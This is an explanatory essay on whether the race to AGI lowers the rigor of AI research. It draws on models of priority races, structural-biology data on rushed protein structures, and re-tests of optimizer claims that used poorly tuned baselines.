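# Competitive pressure and scientific rigor in AI research: how the race to AGI affects the reliability of reported results

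## What race pressure, rigor and reliability mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects to that emphasis on economic value, as part of a broader argument that pursuing such a vague goal makes bad science worse. Several companies nonetheless want to be the first to reach AGI.

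Critics often complain that the race to AGI harms research. They say that people in a hurry try methods without working out why any of them succeed, measure the results badly, publish the flattering numbers, and announce them before outsiders can check them. To judge this complaint, we need to know who is racing, what counts as a "result", and what would make one unreliable, since researchers use "unreliable" in several ways.

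### Who competes, and for what

The most visible competitors are companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and others in China. They compete for users, money and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to beat each other to the stock market, because each thought listing first would help it shape how investors valued both companies, according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic announced its confidential filing on June 1, and OpenAI followed a week later. By December, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, was describing OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last one). ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly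 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model-building unit within a year, about 30 of them for Tencent, in a market where top pay has reached 20 million yuan, or $2.78 million.

States compete too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American laboratories and policymakers fear that if they slowed down alone, China would take the lead. Axios was covering a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down by itself under "intense competitive pressure". States also compete for researchers. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* cites an estimate by the think tank Carnegie China that the share of top AI researchers who work in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%.

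University groups and individual researchers mostly compete for priority, the credit for being first, and losing it to a rival is called being scooped. They also need publications, which can depend on what referees in their field expect. In the interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use leaderboards (public rankings of AI models by score), all three participants from language technology reported that referees expect a comparison with the best current models. Researchers in human-computer interaction and in privacy described no such expectation. Three people is a tiny sample, but the contrast suggests that some of the pressure to top a ranking comes from what referees in one field ask for, rather than from the race to AGI.

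### What counts as a reported result

Machine learning researchers publish mainly through conference papers. A few volunteer referees read each paper and recommend acceptance or rejection, but they rarely rerun the experiments. Many papers appear earlier as preprints on arXiv, a server that CERN Courier (2026) describes as the long-standing main channel for circulating computer science papers before peer review. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) noted that arXiv's stated mission is to share research "quickly and freely" rather than to check its quality. The Decoder reported that authors who submit unchecked chatbot text risk a year's suspension, and that computer scientists must now get surveys and position papers through peer review before posting them. Ordinary research papers need no such review.

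Companies also report results through benchmark scores, announcements and system cards. Either the developer or an independent tester may run a benchmark. An announcement, which can be a blog post or a launch video, goes through whatever internal review the company chooses. In a system card, the developer reports a model's capability and safety tests at release. The developer usually decides which outsiders may test the model beforehand, and no referee can require revisions to the card.

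A mathematical result can be written as a formal proof, which lets a program such as Lean check every step. No other form of result gets so strict a check, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced theorem.

### A small example

Suppose a research group builds a program that recognizes cows in photographs. The group has 10,000 photographs, each labeled "cow" or "no cow". The program learns from 8,000 of them, the training data. The group holds back the other 2,000 as test data, since a program that had already seen the answers could score well from memory. The test data and the rule "count the correct answers" form a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. If test photographs get into the training data, which researchers call contamination, the score is likely to be too high.

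The new program gets 1,860 of the 2,000 right, or 93%. That result means little without a baseline, an existing method to compare it with. Last year's program gets 1,800 right, or 90%. The new one adds a layer and trains on randomly cropped copies of the photographs. To find out which change mattered, the group runs an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution. The program gets 1,855 right without the layer and 1,805 without the cropping. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the cropping, and a paper with a title about the layer would mislead readers even though all its numbers were correct.

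Readers often never learn two other quantities, the tuning budget and the denominator. The tuning budget is the number of settings the group tried, or the compute it spent, to get the best out of a method. If the group tried sixty settings for its own program and ran the old one with its default settings, some of the three-point gap may come from the extra tuning. The denominator is the number of attempts behind the reported successes. If the group compared the programs on twenty collections of photographs and published only the three on which its own program won, readers would see three wins out of three instead of three out of twenty. This is selective reporting, which means publishing favorable results and leaving out the others.

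### Race pressure and its neighbors

Race pressure is the incentive to finish or announce sooner because a rival may get there first. The launch of ChatGPT is a clear example. In late 2022, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, according to four people familiar with the matter, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later, BNN Bloomberg reported. That account doesn't indicate that OpenAI reported a false result, so the episode is evidence of race pressure but not, by itself, of lost rigor.

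In ordinary competition, developers benefit from having the better product, whenever they release it. Race pressure adds a benefit for releasing first, so every extra week of checking puts them at a disadvantage. In AI there is no sharp line between the two, because a company that launches late with a better model can still win users.

Hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence, can occur without competition, and so can carelessness. A researcher working alone with no deadline can still forget to run an ablation. Fraud differs from both because it requires someone to knowingly invent or falsify a result. In *Position*, a paper on unreliable experiments in machine learning, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) blame the problem on a general lack of awareness rather than deliberate acts by individuals. They say misaligned incentives and the pressure to publish positive results contribute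 to that lack of awareness. This pressure is much wider than any race to AGI, and psychology and preclinical cancer biology have also had well-known replication failures.

Whether a research practice is poor and whether it would have happened without a close competitor are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other.

### Kinds of rigor

Rigor means taking enough care with concepts, methods and reporting that the evidence supports the claim. In AI, the word usually refers only to using methods correctly, such as by comparing a system with enough rivals, running ablations and reporting error bars. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues that this narrow meaning has contributed to exaggerated claims about what AI can do, and it distinguishes six kinds of rigor. The questions in the middle column are shortened from the paper.

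| Kind of rigor | Question | For the cow program |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Is the background knowledge sound, and do the researchers state it? | Can a photograph show whether an animal is a cow? (It can. It cannot show whether a person is a criminal, though some researchers have tried.) |
| Normative | Which norms and values shaped the work? | Why count all errors equally, if a farmer minds a missed cow more than a false alarm? |
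| Conceptual | Is it clear what the researchers are studying? | Does a drawing of a cow count? |
| Methodological | Do the methods suit the purpose, and did the researchers apply them properly? | Did the old program get the same tuning budget? |
| Reporting | Do the researchers present the findings clearly and fairly? | Does the paper give all twenty comparisons? |
| Interpretative | Do the conclusions follow from the findings? | "93% on these photographs", or "sees as well as a farmer"? |

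*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, by Nguyen of Google DeepMind, divides rigor differently, into conceptual rigor (clear terms), epistemic rigor (results that others can reproduce, predict and explain) and operational rigor (systems that perform reliably in use). Nguyen uses "epistemic" much more broadly than Olteanu and colleagues, who apply it only to background knowledge. He mainly argues that modern AI has advanced through operational rigor while the other two kinds lagged. AI developers lack the kind of theory that tells aircraft engineers roughly how a wing will behave before they test it, so testing substitutes for understanding. This complicates the complaint about haste, because a company can test a product thoroughly against its performance targets and still have little idea why it works, and it would be odd to call that company simply careless.

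The six-part division is more useful for tracing the effects of a race, though, because it separates the experiment from the report of it. A rush to announce could easily ruin the report while leaving the experiment intact.

### Four senses of reliability

Reliability is how likely a reported result is to hold up when others repeat it or test it under fair conditions.

The least demanding standard is that the same code gives the same number. For example, another group downloads the cow program and the photographs, runs the test and gets 1,860. This catches invented figures and copying errors but not contamination, because the rerun would reproduce the inflated score.

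A stricter standard is that a new experiment agrees with the original. Someone rebuilds the program from its description, or tests it on newly gathered photographs, and it still beats the older program. Herrmann and colleagues regard this as the standard that matters for science, and say only that rerunning old code may be a necessary condition for it. Nguyen distinguishes more finely between a method that gives statistically similar values when someone reimplements it and a conclusion that survives a change in the experimental set-up. He argues that AI starts with an advantage here because researchers can copy code, data and models. Yet different implementations of a learning algorithm can perform very differently, and researchers often change their minds about which algorithm is best when they alter or widen the experiment.

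Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In a well-known study that Nguyen cites, image classifiers were much more likely to recognize cows against grass than on a beach. A program that mostly detected grass could score 93% on photographs of pastures, and the result would replicate on new pastures even though the program did not recognize cows.

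Last, the wording of a claim may not match the evidence for it. Olteanu and colleagues discuss a system with a high score on a mathematics benchmark. Its developers could report that it solves linear algebra questions from a textbook accurately, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Both claims rest on the same score, but the stronger one also needs evidence about what "reasoning" and "expert" mean and whether the benchmark tests either. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a result "held up" and both be right, if one is judging the score and the other is judging how the press release described it.

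### Exploring and confirming

Exploratory research looks for something that works, while confirmatory research tests a claim that the researchers fixed beforehand. The group that tried sixty settings, an extra layer and some cropping was exploring. To confirm its finding, it would write down a claim and a plan for analyzing the answers before collecting new photographs. The claim might be that the new program beats the old one on photographs from unfamiliar farms when both get the same tuning budget. Some researchers preregister their studies, which means they file such a plan in a public registry before they start.

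Exploratory and confirmatory research are both legitimate because they guard against opposite mistakes. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) says that exploration should be sensitive, so that it picks up whatever might work, and confirmation should be specific, so that it weeds out false positives. Without exploration, a field would soon run out of claims to confirm. AI researchers also need to explore because theory seldom predicts how a large neural network will behave, so they take a baseline they can reproduce and see what improves it.

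The harm comes when someone presents exploration as confirmation, so "they just try things until something works" is a weak criticism of an AI laboratory unless the laboratory then reports the outcome as a test. When researchers pick the best of sixty settings, part of its lead is usually luck, and they can come to believe sincerely that they had expected it to win. Herrmann and colleagues argue that most current experimental work in machine learning has this fault: it looks like a test of a new method, but the researchers have in effect searched for a setting in which the method wins. Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 articles in biostatistics and reached a similar conclusion about studies of statistical methods. Biostatisticians are not racing to AGI, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming the race.

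### The argument in four premises

With these terms the complaint about the race becomes an argument that one can take apart.

1. Rewards go to those who are first and visible.
2. Such rewards favor haste over care.
3. In AI this shows in how researchers try out methods, measure them, select results and announce them.
4. The usual checks do not make up for it.

If all four hold, reported results in AI are less reliable than they would be without the race. Nobody can observe how reliable they would be without it, so the evidence for this comparison has to be indirect.

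Premise 1 is the easiest to support, at least for investors' money and public attention. Premise 2 is less obvious than it looks, because taking risks and moving fast are not the same as measuring poorly. People inside the companies do believe a version of it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whose remarks appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, wrote that competitive pressure rewards whoever will "move fastest and accept the most risk". Models of races also support the point about speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three racing laboratories that complete in 18 months a period of development that would take 69 months under a common rule. But if a false claim came to light within days and had serious consequences for its author, even a laboratory in a hurry would have reason to check its numbers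 first. How far premise 2 holds therefore depends on premise 4.

Premise 3 could be true even if the race had little to do with it. Critics were pointing out problems with experimental comparisons in machine learning by 2006, and Herrmann and colleagues trace published warnings back to 1988. Linking a practice to the race would require evidence that it gets worse as rivals draw closer or is less common where nobody is racing.

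At premise 4, competition may work in favor of reliability. A company that wants to announce first also wants to show that its rival's announcement was wrong, and it has the staff and computers to try. Whether it can depends on what the rival released. An outsider with the model, code and test questions can check most of a claim within days or weeks, but one with only a score from a blog post has almost nothing to rerun.

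## Why competing to be first can lower quality

Premise 2, that rewards for being first favor haste over care, can hold even if no one is lazy or dishonest. A simple model shows how an honest researcher who fears a rival could reasonably decide to stop checking early.

### When to stop checking

Suppose the quality of a result after time t is 1 − e^(−t). Quality rises fast at first and then levels off near 1, roughly as it would if the first rerun of an experiment caught more mistakes than the tenth. A rival is working on the same problem and may publish at any moment, at a constant rate λ. The chance that the researcher is still ahead at time t is then e^(−λt). If she publishes first, her reward is proportional to the quality of her result, and if she loses she gets nothing. Her expected reward from stopping at time t is

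e^(−λt) × (1 − e^(−t)).

Waiting raises quality but lowers the researcher's chance of being first. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(−t) = λ/(1 + λ), so quality at the best stopping point is 1/(1 + λ). In a quiet field, with λ = 0.1, she stops at t = 2.4 and quality is 0.91. In a crowded field, with λ = 1, she stops at t = 0.69 and quality is 0.50. Keeping to the slower schedule in the crowded field would improve her work, but her expected reward would fall from 0.25 to 0.08 because the rival would usually publish first.

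Now let the loser keep a share s of the reward. The expected reward becomes

(s + (1 − s)e^(−λt)) × (1 − e^(−t)),

and at λ = 1 the best quality is 1/(2(1 − s)), as long as s is below one half. If the loser keeps 20%, quality rises from 0.50 to 0.625. The researcher is no more conscientious than before, but carelessness has become less profitable.

The size of the reward doesn't affect the best stopping point in any of these cases, because doubling the reward doubles the value of both winning and quality. A larger reward leads researchers to stop earlier only if it attracts more rivals, which raises λ, or if a larger share of it goes to the winner, which lowers s.

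The model leaves out a good deal. The rival's speed is fixed, whereas a real rival would hurry too. The researcher can stop sooner but cannot work harder or hire help. Nobody chooses whether to enter the race. The only penalty for delay is the risk of losing, and there is no penalty for an error once the result is out.

Hill and Stein (2025) fill two of these gaps in *Race to the Bottom*. In their model, two scientists first decide how much to invest in starting a project and then how long to work on it, and neither can see the other's progress. Important projects promise more credit, so both scientists invest more in starting them. Each therefore expects a competitor and finishes sooner. The model implies that scientists will do their worst work on the most important problems.

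### Protein structures

Structural biology is unusually suitable for testing this because the quality of its results can be measured separately from their importance. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, mostly by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it, and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Journals require them to deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 deposits, each the first structure of its protein.

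They built their index of quality from three scores: the level of detail in the X-ray data, how well the model fits data that the scientists set aside for checking, and how many of the protein's bonds have implausible angles. The archive calculates or verifies these scores itself, so a laboratory cannot inflate its own. To measure competition, they looked for priority races, in which one team's structure became public when another team had already deposited a near-identical one. They also estimated each protein's importance by predicting how often other researchers would cite its structure, using facts that scientists would have known at the start, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it.

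They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with proteins at the 10th. Races were about 60% more common for the important proteins, from a base rate of around 6%. Scientists also deposited the important structures two and a half months sooner, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure of median quality into the bottom quarter. The quality gap also appeared among projects run by the same lead scientist, so it can't be explained entirely by careless scientists choosing important proteins.

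Some of the quality gap may arise because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for size and complexity shrank the gap by only about a tenth, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A comparison with structural genomics consortia is better evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation. These consortia aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, while ordinary laboratories publish on more than four-fifths. If difficulty explained everything, quality should fall with importance just as steeply in the consortia, but it fell less than half as steeply. The two groups did equally good work on unimportant proteins, and the consortia did increasingly better work than ordinary laboratories as importance rose. From this difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowers the quality of important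 structures by 0.4 standard deviations, a little over half of the raw gap. They consider the estimate conservative because consortium scientists may also care somewhat about priority.

The consortia were also faster, taking 0.6 years on average from X-ray data to deposit, compared with 1.7 years elsewhere. This was partly because they often skipped writing a paper, so a short project was not necessarily rushed.

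Structures that were actually in a race were only 0.018 standard deviations worse than the rest, a difference well within the margin of error. Hill and Stein reply that scientists hurry because they fear a rival, and that recorded races are a poor measure of that fear because competitors in this secretive field often don't know about each other. They therefore turned to human proteins, which attract more races than those of other species. The extra competition associated with human proteins went with quality about 0.2 standard deviations lower. This inference fails if structures of human proteins are worse for some other reason. Hill and Stein checked the most likely one, complexity, and found that human proteins were slightly simpler, if anything. Still, the evidence that expecting a rival lowers quality is much stronger than the evidence that actually having one does.

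A survey experiment supports the same reading. The researchers asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told a randomly chosen group that a competing team almost certainly existed, and told the rest that one almost certainly did not. Those who expected a competitor said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Their planned checks changed much less: a score covering six precautions, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing code, fell by 3.4%, and the most substantial precautions fell by 5% to 10%. Either these scientists would make up most of the time by working harder, or they were reluctant to admit which precautions they would skip. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers, in fields from ecology to optics and social psychology but not computer science, gave broadly similar results.

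### What losing costs

The race model depends heavily on how much of the reward the loser keeps. Hill and Stein (2025) measured this in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, using 1,611 races from the same archive. They focused on races where both teams had finished before either published, so that the two papers differed mainly in which came out first.

The losing papers received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The races were still far from winner-take-all, since the losers received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. The effect on careers lasted longer. Scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34% fewer. The split in citations also depended on reputation. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations, while an obscure laboratory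 that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

Scientists expect losing a race to be much more common and damaging than the evidence suggests. The 822 scientists Hill and Stein surveyed put the chance of losing between submission and publication at 27%, while the archive suggests about 3%. They also expected a loser to get 59% fewer citations. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not".

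In the race model, this mistake can lower quality. A loser with 21% fewer citations keeps 79% of the winner's reward. At λ = 1, a scientist who expects to keep at least half has no reason to hurry, because nothing else in the model penalizes delay. If she believes that she would keep only 41%, she stops at a quality of 0.85. These figures don't include the harm to her later career, so the true share is lower than 79%. Even so, part of the haste seems to come from a false belief, and accurate information might reduce it without any change in the rewards.

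### An experiment with colored tiles

In real-world protein data, competition varies along with importance and difficulty, but a laboratory experiment can change competition alone. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) gave 260 students a series of grids of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue. Players uncovered tiles one at a time and could guess the majority color at any point. A correct guess earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and points were worth money. Some players worked alone. Others played against the recorded performance of an earlier player and scored nothing on a grid if that player had already guessed it correctly. The journal reviewed and accepted the study plan before the researchers collected the data.

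Players facing a competitor uncovered about 3.7 fewer tiles per grid, and their accuracy fell by 7 percentage points, even though a wrong answer lost them as much as a right one earned. In science, the penalty for a false finding is usually weaker because it tends to come late, if at all.

Half of the players had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could try to win by solving the problems faster instead of guessing earlier. Tiokhin and Derex expected competition to make these players faster but found no sign that it did. Players with a competitor again uncovered fewer tiles and made more mistakes. They may have guessed early because it is less tiring than doing arithmetic quickly.

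The game differs greatly from research. The competitor was a recording and could not react, every grid had a known answer, and nothing depended on earlier answers. A scientist whose next project builds on the current one has a reason to get the current one right, and Tiokhin and Derex suspect that players in that position would be more careful.

### Poor methods without bad intentions

Poor methods can also spread without any researcher deciding to check less. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) apply Darwin's reasoning to laboratories. Selection requires only that research habits vary, that some habits lead to more publications, and that students learn habits from successful supervisors. If quick, weak studies produce more papers, the laboratories that favor them will train more of the next generation, even if every scientist in them is sincere. In the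 paper's simulation, methods deteriorate and false discoveries multiply even though nobody cheats. Replication by other laboratories slows the decline but does not stop it.

Smaldino and McElreath's evidence concerns statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. They collected 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioral sciences from 1960 to 2011 and found an average power of 0.24 for small effects, which means a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. Power showed no upward trend over those five decades, even though methodologists had complained about low power in psychology since 1962.

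That record fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since large samples are also expensive. The theory concerns how many papers a scientist publishes, which is slightly different from a race, because a laboratory can publish many weak papers without having a rival. For AI, it supports criticism of how universities and companies hire and promote researchers more than criticism of the race to AGI. Asking AI researchers whether they cut corners would not show whether the theory applies to them, because selection in hiring and promotion can lower standards without any individual noticing.

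*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulates scientists competing to publish first. The scientists differ in how large a sample they collect before publishing. A larger sample makes a study more informative but takes longer to collect, so a rival is more likely to publish first. Each new generation tends to copy the most successful scientists of the last. When being first brings large rewards, samples shrink over the generations and findings become less reliable.

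The researchers also simulated reforms. Increasing the reward for second place reduced the harm, just as raising s does in the race model. *eLife* and the PLOS journals already do something similar, called scoop protection, by considering a paper even if a rival has recently published the same finding. Making each study harder to set up, as compulsory preregistration would, also helped because it penalizes anyone who runs many small studies. But higher rewards for negative results made research worse. The companion essay *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* explains that a small study often finds nothing even when there is something to find, so scientists in the simulation could earn steady rewards from such studies despite having little chance of detecting anything.

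One referee quoted in the essay found the main results "a bit inevitable" given the assumptions. That criticism is fair for the harm from priority rewards, which follows almost directly from the assumption that small studies finish first. The result about negative findings is less obvious, and it is a reason for caution about trying to reduce selective reporting by rewarding failed experiments regardless of their quality. Tiokhin told Biocompare that scoop protection is "no panacea".

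### What competition does for science

Rewarding priority also has benefits. Scientists have to disclose a discovery to get credit for it, which lets others use it. Competition can also make people work harder. Tiokhin and Derex acknowledge that several earlier experiments found this effect with similar tasks, including arithmetic, and that their own game was unusual in offering an easier way to win. In a survey of scientists reported in *The culture of scientific research*, respondents believed that competition for jobs and funding brings out the best in people but also creates incentives for poor practice. Of those who commented on competition's effects on scientists, 29% mentioned behavior such as rushing, cutting corners or using less rigorous methods.

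A rushed result may even be better than a slow one if others can easily improve it. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, an ornithologist who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 species. If he had published half of it a year earlier, someone else could have added the missing species without redoing his work. A low-quality protein structure is harder to improve because the next team usually has to grow a new crystal and start again. Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

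Rivals also have a motive to find each other's errors, and the race model can give a rough idea of how much this helps. Suppose that quality is the chance that a result is right, that a wrong result earns full credit unless someone exposes it, and that exposure leaves its author with a net loss equal to that credit. At λ = 1, a researcher does best with a quality of 0.75 if others expose every error, and 0.50 if they expose half. If they expose a quarter or fewer, the researcher does best to publish at once, without checking anything.

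Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that other researchers replicate less than 1% of psychological studies, and they note that researchers often dispute failed replications of their own work. Until recently, one leading psychology journal refused to publish failed replications of studies it had published. Competing researchers have little reason to spend a year correcting a result if they get no credit for it.

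### How closely AI resembles these cases

According to Hill and Stein, their result would carry over to another field only if researchers can tell in advance which projects are important, losing carries a significant penalty, and quality comes from steady work rather than lucky breakthroughs.

AI meets the first condition well. Public benchmarks let everyone see which scores would attract attention. Famous open questions serve the same purpose in mathematics, such as the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, which was the object of a race in 2026. On the second condition, the prizes are large, but losers can still gain something, because a late but better model can win users. The third condition holds for work that mostly takes time, such as repeating runs, tuning the baseline properly and searching for contamination. It holds less well for finding a new method, which may take luck. If the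 protein results carry over, a race should damage the testing of AI methods more than their invention.

Preprints could raise or lower quality, because they protect finished work from being scooped but also make it easier to publish unfinished work. In the survey for *Scooped!*, 80% of structural biologists said that they rarely or never circulate a paper before a journal publishes it, and a finished structure typically stays hidden for two to six months. A rival can overtake them in that time through no fault of their own. AI researchers who post a preprint avoid this risk because they can claim priority on the day they finish. However, they can also claim it before the work is really finished, since a preprint doesn't need a referee's approval.

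The biggest difference is how much it costs to check a result. Repeating a protein structure costs about $120,000 and requires a new crystal. Once a company releases a model, an outsider can test it on new questions within hours, often for very little money, without rebuilding anything. A careless benchmark score for a released model is therefore more like Sibley's survey than like a blurry crystal. If outsiders do retest the model and publicize what they find, the chance of exposure is high, and in the race model a high chance of exposure makes more checking worthwhile.

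This protection doesn't cover everything AI researchers report. Checking a claim that one training method beats another may require retraining both models from scratch, which only a few companies can afford for the largest models.

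## Trying many methods without finding out why one works

Few outsiders can afford to retrain the models, so most readers have to trust the comparison behind a claim that one training method beats another. Several habits can make that comparison misleading. Researchers change many things at once and skip the ablations. They tune their own method carefully but barely tune the baseline. They run each method with only one random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the training examples. After seeing the result, they think of an explanation and present it as a finding.

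Researchers who try many methods until one works learn that it worked, but not which part of it mattered or why. That may be enough for exploring ideas, but not for confirming a result.

### How a three-point gain can disappear

The cow program learns by correcting its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, after each batch of photographs. An optimizer is the rule for making these corrections. Its most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how large the corrections are. If the rate is too low, the program learns slowly, and if it is too high, they overshoot.

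Suppose a group invents a new optimizer and tries it at four learning rates. It runs the old optimizer only once, at 0.0003, because an earlier paper used that rate. The table gives the share of the 2,000 test photographs the program would get right in each run, including the three the group skipped.

| Learning rate | Old optimizer | New optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 90.0% | 91.8% |
| 0.001 | 91.6% | 93.0% |
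| 0.003 | 92.9% | 92.1% |
| 0.01 | 91.2% | 85.0% |

The group publishes its best result, 93.0%, next to the old optimizer's 90.0%. Both numbers are correct, and the new optimizer seems to be three percentage points better.

A referee might ask the group to run both optimizers at the same learning rate, but the winner would then depend on which rate the group picks. At 0.001 the new optimizer wins by 1.4 points, and at 0.003 the old one wins by 0.8.

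A better test gives the old optimizer the same four trials. Its best score is then 92.9%, which shrinks the gap to 0.1 points, or two photographs. The group then repeats each optimizer's best run with two more seeds. The old one scores 92.9%, 93.2% and 92.6%, and the new one scores 93.0%, 92.7% and 93.1%. The averages are almost identical, and changing the seed affects the score more than changing the optimizer does.

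By then, the paper may already include a paragraph on how the new optimizer "smooths the path to a solution". Readers may find this explanation convincing even though the gain it was meant to explain has disappeared.

An equal tuning budget isn't always easy to define. If the new optimizer has three settings to adjust and the old one has one, four trials search the old one's options much more thoroughly. An old method may also benefit from years of tuning by other people, which nobody counts. Researchers can at least report how many trials they ran for each method and what range of values they tried.

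### The alchemy dispute

Researchers complained about these habits long before the present race. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, made the complaints famous in December 2017, when he said in a speech at the field's main conference that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting a prize that he and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, had won for a paper they wrote ten years earlier. Rahimi granted that alchemists had learned to make glass and medicines despite their mistaken theories. But he didn't want health care to depend on systems that nobody understood, and he asked for simple experiments and theorems that would explain the methods.

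Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that useful inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as steam engines came before thermodynamics. He added that researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than a decade because no theory explained why they worked.

LeCun's examples give good reason to use a method before anyone can explain it. But researchers don't need a theory to properly tune the method they compare it with, so the examples don't excuse poor tuning.

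*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes four trends: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify the source of a gain, using mathematics to impress rather than clarify, and choosing words that overstate what a system can do. The examples include some of Lipton and Steinhardt's own papers.

One of their examples of disguised speculation is batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. It worked very well. Its inventors said this was because it reduced "internal covariate shift", a change in the distribution of those signals, but they never specified how to measure it. Other researchers repeated the explanation as fact, and later work suggested it was wrong.

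Lipton and Steinhardt cite a re-test of language models by Melis and colleagues as an example of misattributed gains. A series of papers had credited their improvements to complicated new network designs. When Melis and colleagues tuned all the designs equally, the LSTM, a design that had barely changed since 1997, scored best.

In a short 2018 position paper called *Winner's Curse?*, Sculley, Rahimi and colleagues linked these faults to the field's pace, arguing that results had advanced faster than experimental standards and that this had sometimes slowed progress. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that a shortage of experienced referees and attention from journalists and investors also contributed, with some investors funding startups on the strength of a single paper. They labeled this speculation. Both papers rely on selected examples, so neither shows how common the faults were or whether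 the field's pace caused them.

### Optimizers with equal tuning

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured the damage more systematically by running a large version of the optimizer comparison above. They studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining accounted for over 95% of the cost of training DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, so a much faster optimizer would be very valuable. Wen and colleagues list eight alternatives to AdamW, the standard optimizer, with claimed speedups of 2× and one with a claimed speedup of 3×, yet few developers had adopted any of them.

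A speedup of 2× means AdamW needs twice as much training text as the other optimizer to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The researchers compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with between 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters. On the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time for each optimizer, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They used these results to estimate the best settings for the largest model. They also varied the length of training, from about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter to 160.

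No optimizer came close to a 2× speedup. The best speedup was 1.4× at 130 million parameters, roughly 1.3× at 300 million and 520 million, and about 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, Muon, one of the strongest new optimizers, no longer produced a more capable model than AdamW. After the longest training runs, the Muon model averaged 67.0% on ten standard tests and the AdamW model 67.2%.

Much of the missing speedup had come from a weak baseline. Several earlier papers had run AdamW with settings from OpenAI's 2020 recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe and made a 100-million-parameter model train nearly twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore appear to nearly double training speed just because it was compared with AdamW at the old settings.

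The optimizer Soap offers some further support for this diagnosis. Its inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and the 1.4× speedup they claimed was the closest to what Wen and colleagues found.

Sophia's inventors, who claimed a 2× speedup, did tune AdamW's learning rate. However, their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which meant AdamW needed a much lower learning rate than it does with proper shuffling. When the text was properly shuffled, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters. The incomplete shuffling was a software mistake rather than a shortcut, and a group with plenty of time could have made it.

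Wen and colleagues also found that comparing optimizers at identical settings can be unfair. Weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, works best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Stopping the comparison early can also mislead, because an optimizer that leads halfway through training may be overtaken by the end.

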